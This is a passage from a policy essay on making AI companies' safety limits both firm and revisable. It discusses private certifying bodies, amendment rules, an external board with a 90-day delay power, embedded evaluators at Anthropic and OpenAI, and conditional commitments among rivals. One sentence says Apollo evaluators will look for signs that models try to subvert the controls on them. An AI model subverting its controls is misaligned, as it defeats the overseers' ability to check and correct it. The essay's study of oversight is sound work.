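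Under his plan, the government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Each body could revise its standards without waiting for a legislature, and the government could see which approach worked best.

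The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts adopt part of this idea by using independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, and supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act. In a statement that Capitol Releases published, he said that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and called for a competitive market of verifiers.

Competition can also reward leniency. Suppose meeting one body's standards costs a company $50 million a year and meeting another's costs $20 million. If both give the same legal protection, the company saves $30 million a year by choosing the more lenient body, and the stricter one loses business. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, and a government that can withdraw a body's authorisation has some power to stop it. But officials would first have to recognise that a body's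 standards were too low, which takes much of the expertise and speed that Ball doubts a regulator would have.

Joining is voluntary, so the legal protection also has to be worth more to a company than the standards cost. A company might accept $50 million of testing to avoid $200 million in expected lawsuits. But if the body then told it to hold back a model worth $4 billion, the company would do better to leave and face the lawsuits. The plan could improve everyday precautions, but it would not hold a company to a very costly limit unless leaving exposed the company to far greater liability. This is also why the groups that wrote to the Senate want audits to be compulsory.

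The protection also disadvantages the public, because someone hurt by a criminal who misused a model could lose the chance to claim compensation from its developer. The SAFE AI Act would instead increase liability for a different kind of harm, the unintended actions that models themselves take against third parties. A legislature could combine the two, protecting certified companies when customers misuse a model but making every company pay when its own model breaks into someone else's computers.

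## Which designs combine a firm limit with room to revise it?

A legislature or a company can set a firm limit and still leave a way to correct it. Much depends on the amendment rule, which can entrench the limit by making it harder to change than an ordinary decision. The amendment rules in constitutions and company law differ in whom they slow down and in what happens if nobody acts.

### Notice and supermajorities

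Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election in between. Voters who dislike the change can replace the people proposing it. A company could similarly vote on a change, publish the exact wording and the reasons for it, hear objections for a fixed period, and then vote again. The old wording would bind the company until the second vote.

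Requiring a delay before a limit can be loosened works best against a temptation that fades. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $4 billion by releasing a model six months early. If loosening the rule took six months, the company would gain nothing by starting the process once the model was ready. It could start sooner, but that would reveal its plan in advance. A delay doesn't stop leaders who are willing to wait, and it keeps a mistaken limit in force throughout the waiting period. An emergency exception would help with mistakes, but someone outside the company would have to declare the emergency. Otherwise, leaders could use the exception to skip the wait.

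A supermajority rule requires more agreement instead of more time. Two-thirds of each house of Congress must propose an amendment to the US Constitution, and three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must ratify it. In Britain, changing a company's articles requires 75% of the votes cast by shareholders.

Suppose a seven-member board votes on whether to loosen a limit. Each director judges independently and objects to 50% of bad changes and 10% of good ones.

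| Votes needed to loosen | Bad changes blocked | Good changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 6 of 7 | 94% | 15% |

The stricter rule stops nearly all the bad changes, but it also blocks about one good change in seven. These figures assume that the directors judge independently. Seven directors who owe their seats to the same founders and read the same briefing may vote almost as one person, in which case requiring a supermajority adds little protection.

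### Consent to loosen but not to tighten

Under Delaware company law, if a charter amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class must approve it in a separate vote. An amendment that improves those rights doesn't need the separate vote. An AI company could adopt a similar rule that lets it tighten a limit on its own but requires an outside body's consent to loosen it.

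Under the US Clean Water Act, officials renewing a factory's permit to discharge waste generally cannot set weaker limits than before. They can do so only on certain grounds, such as a technical error in the old permit or new information that was unavailable when they issued it. Keeping up with a competitor is not one of those grounds. A similar list for an AI company would make it easier to tell a correction from a concession to competitive pressure, because the company would have to show what it had learned.

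Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic described its May 2026 rewrite of a weapons threshold as more accurate, although the new threshold seems harder to cross. A company can also pair a weaker rule with a stronger one and call the revision neutral, so the outside body should classify each change separately. Much depends on who gives the consent, as with Anthropic's trust, which the founders and employees may be able to overrule together.

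### Expiry dates

Congress gave several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date. It renewed some of them repeatedly, but the last ones lapsed without a repeal vote in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a bill to renew them.

An expiry date helps whichever side benefits from inaction. If a company's limit lapses every two years unless the board renews it, leaders who want to escape the limit only have to do nothing. If an exception to the limit lapses instead, those leaders have to make their case again each time. A company that needs to revisit its limits regularly can set a review date but keep the old limit in force until the review produces a new one.

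### A fixed core with technical annexes

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, makes some of its terms much easier to change than others. Countries can adjust the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the result binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This has let governments speed up the phase-out as substitutes improved, without renegotiating the treaty.

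For an AI company, the core might be the sample ceiling, which bars the company from deploying a model above a stated capability without outside approval. The annexes would contain the tests, security measures and methods for estimating risk. This split would address much of the argument for adaptation, because detailed rules go out of date fastest.

Leaders could make the core meaningless by changing an annex. If the annex defines the capability threshold, a company can leave "will not deploy" untouched and raise the threshold until no model reaches it. So the definition of the threshold needs nearly as much protection as the core, and only the ways of measuring it should be easy to change. The core also has to include the amendment rule. Otherwise the company could repeal the requirement for outside consent and then loosen any limit.

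### Hall's board and Meta's

Amendment rules that require outside consent need a body to give it. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Andrew Hall suggests that Anthropic start with an external board of five to seven members, with a contractual right to see safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. A board vote or a formal employee petition could delay any deployment for 90 days while independent reviewers examined it. Hall includes employees because they may notice a danger before any director or regulator does.

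The board's mandate would be limited to preventing a dictatorship by the company, a government or an AI system. A model that helped ordinary criminals make a weapon might fall outside that mandate unless the company widened it.

A temporary delay limits the cost of a false alarm. If six months are worth $4 billion, a mistaken 90-day delay costs the company about $2 billion, which is large but does not justify abandoning the arrangement. The board could only delay a release, so a company that disagreed with the reviewers could go ahead on day 91. By then the public might know what the reviewers thought, and the company would have lost the advantage of speed.

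Hall, who has helped Meta design oversight of its content decisions, cites the company's Oversight Board as an example of a body with powers based on contract. Meta set it up to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2019 put $130 million into a trust to fund it. Meta has to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations on policy.

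In 2023 the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta followed the binding ruling and took the video down, but it declined the Board's non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes.

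The Oversight Board is therefore a good precedent for a company obeying outsiders in particular cases even when it disagrees, but a poor one for entrenchment, because Meta kept control of the rules. The Board also reviews posts that people have usually already seen, whereas a similar board at an AI company would have to act before a release, on technical evidence, with far more money at stake.

### Embedded evaluators

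A board that meets occasionally also needs someone who knows what is happening inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early attempt at this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

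In September 2026 Amodei promised embedded evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic to assess training processes as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says pooled or government funding would be better.

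Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic can require the METR staff to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. METR, for its part, has no power to block Anthropic's models.

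The right to publish has already proved useful. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its automated research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which showed readers where the gaps were. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had worked mainly through the customer interface, with some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

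OpenAI began more cautiously, announcing pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. One of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, with access only to agreed areas. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

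Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer described a hidden problem and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo might be able to report only the refusal.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found them much more restrictive than that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite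 finding.

Even with full access, evaluators would still be weaker than the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banks do not choose whether to pay their supervisors, and that supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to actions such as blocking a dividend. Embedded evaluators can only publish their findings, but Hall's board could act on them if a serious finding automatically started the 90-day delay.

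### Promises that wait for rivals

A company can sign a promise that binds it only once its rivals have also signed. Hall would specify which rivals must sign, while Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a certain number of signatures.

Treaties have used both a numerical threshold and a list of required members. The Paris climate agreement took effect less than a year after its adoption, once at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has still not taken effect because several of them have never ratified it. If a promise among AI companies names every important rival, no signatory has to stop alone, but any one of those rivals can keep the promise from taking effect. A numerical threshold is easier to reach but may leave out the most reckless company.

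*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies such promises with a model from evolutionary game theory. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. A developer who skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

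If both developers skip precautions, they reach the prize s times as fast but lose it with probability p. When the prize is much larger than the other costs and benefits, both do better by being careful if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. But a developer who skips precautions against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so in this model carelessness tends to spread unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, the developers would be better off if all were careful, but competition tends to make them careless.

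Han and colleagues then let developers in their model promise to be careful. The promise binds only if both developers make it. A developer who breaks it loses speed as a punishment, but one who refuses to promise faces no punishment. In a simulated population of 100, more successful strategies spread because others copy them.

When the risk was low, most developers openly refused to promise and took risks. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers promised to be careful, kept their promise, punished those who broke theirs, and skipped precautions when competing with anyone who refused to promise. At higher risks, developers were careful even without a promise. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Punishing all careless developers, whether or not they had promised to be careful, did worse. If this punishment was effective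 and placed little burden on the punisher, it discouraged risks that were worth taking under the model's assumptions. If it was weak, a lot of carelessness remained in the middle range.

The model supports making promises conditional, since a developer gained nothing by refusing to sign when its rival responded by dropping its own precautions. But if those precautions protect the public, dropping them is an alarming way to put pressure on a rival. The model also assumes that developers can see and punish each other's carelessness. When the punishment was inefficient, some developers made the promise and broke it.

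The most doubtful assumption is that the only harm from a disaster is that the careless developer loses its winnings. In the model, when s is 1.5, going faster is worth a 30% chance of disaster, which makes no sense if the disaster could kill people outside the race. Including their losses would shrink the range in which risk-taking is worthwhile and weaken the case for letting developers refuse. Han and colleagues studied pairs of developers, though they expect similar results with more.

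### Antitrust law

Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay releasing better products can look like such a restraint.

Good intentions are not an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. AI companies that agreed to allow time for safety research would have better motives than the carmakers, but they too would be agreeing not to compete on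 a technology.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. A shared testing standard is easier to defend, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. A joint decision to pause training for six months is much closer to an agreement to limit output. Even a public offer to stop if a named rival stops could attract attention as an invitation to collude.

A law that required every company to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other. The government can also approve some voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used that power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Either way, a conditional promise about pace probably needs the government's help before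 it can bind anyone.

### What companies could publish now

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose steps that one company can take without a contract, a law or its rivals' agreement. They want every developer to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can stop a system, and who is accountable for approving it; who outside the company checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

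An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under observation. A company that has never tested its power to stop should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after being challenged, because a count of stops could reflect either good supervision or bad planning.

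The company would publish a map showing who holds each power and who can override them. It would also publish a summary of each important decision, including the name of the person who made it and whether anyone objected beforehand. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay private.

Finally, the company would publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose one model takes ten months to build and three to check, and the next takes four to build and five to check. If the company then starts a third model immediately and builds it in four months, it will finish before the team has checked the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat such figures as a warning and not as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be a bad one. They therefore want the company to state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the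 next step.

Until an outside supervisor exists, the company would measure both periods itself, and it could ignore its own rule if it accepted some embarrassment. So the first stage is another revisable promise, though outsiders could check it more easily than most. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The authors present their fifty historical precedents as illustrations, not as proof that the plan would work.

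### Two tests

These designs can fail by letting leaders loosen a sound limit because a rival is catching up, or by keeping a limit in place after new evidence shows that it is too strict.

| Design | Leaders want to loosen a sound limit | Evidence shows the limit is too strict | Error it mainly risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice | The limit holds for six months, then goes | The mistake lasts six more months | Losing a sound limit to patient leaders |
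| Six votes out of seven | Two directors can block the change | Two directors can block the correction | Keeping a mistaken limit, or losing a sound one if directors think alike |
| Outside consent to loosen | The outside body refuses | It agrees, if it understands the evidence | Keeping a mistaken limit, because refusing is safer for the body |
| Exceptions that expire | Leaders get a temporary exception at most | The company must keep renewing the exception | Keeping a mistaken limit through inaction |
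| Fixed core, revisable annexes | Leaders try to weaken an annex instead | Quick to fix in an annex, slow in the core | Losing the substance of a limit while the wording stays |
| Hall's board | A release waits 90 days | The board can allow a release but cannot correct the limit | Losing a sound limit once the delay ends |
| Embedded evaluators | The public may find out | Evaluators can confirm the evidence | Losing a sound limit, because they cannot stop anything |
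| Mutual conditional promise | Other signatories can punish the company | All the signatories may have to agree | Keeping a mistaken limit, or losing a sound one if a rival leaves |

A company can offset some of these weaknesses by combining designs. Suppose it can tighten any limit at once but needs an outside body's consent to loosen a core one. When it asks for that consent, it must say what it has learned since the limit was set. Embedded evaluators publish their assessment of that evidence within 30 days, and the outside body decides within 60. Any exception lasts a year.

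Leaders worried about a rival would have no new evidence about safety to offer, and the evaluators could say so publicly. If the evidence was real, the company would wait two months. Using the earlier invented figures, the wait would cost about $1.3 billion, compared with $4 billion under a six-month notice rule. The company would also need a quick way to appeal if the body missed its deadline or refused out of caution.

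This combination meets only some of the seven requirements for an enforceable ceiling. It still needs someone with the power to punish a company that ignores the body's decision, and evaluators who can judge the evidence without relying on the company to explain it. The pilots at OpenAI show how easily a company can narrow what evaluators see.
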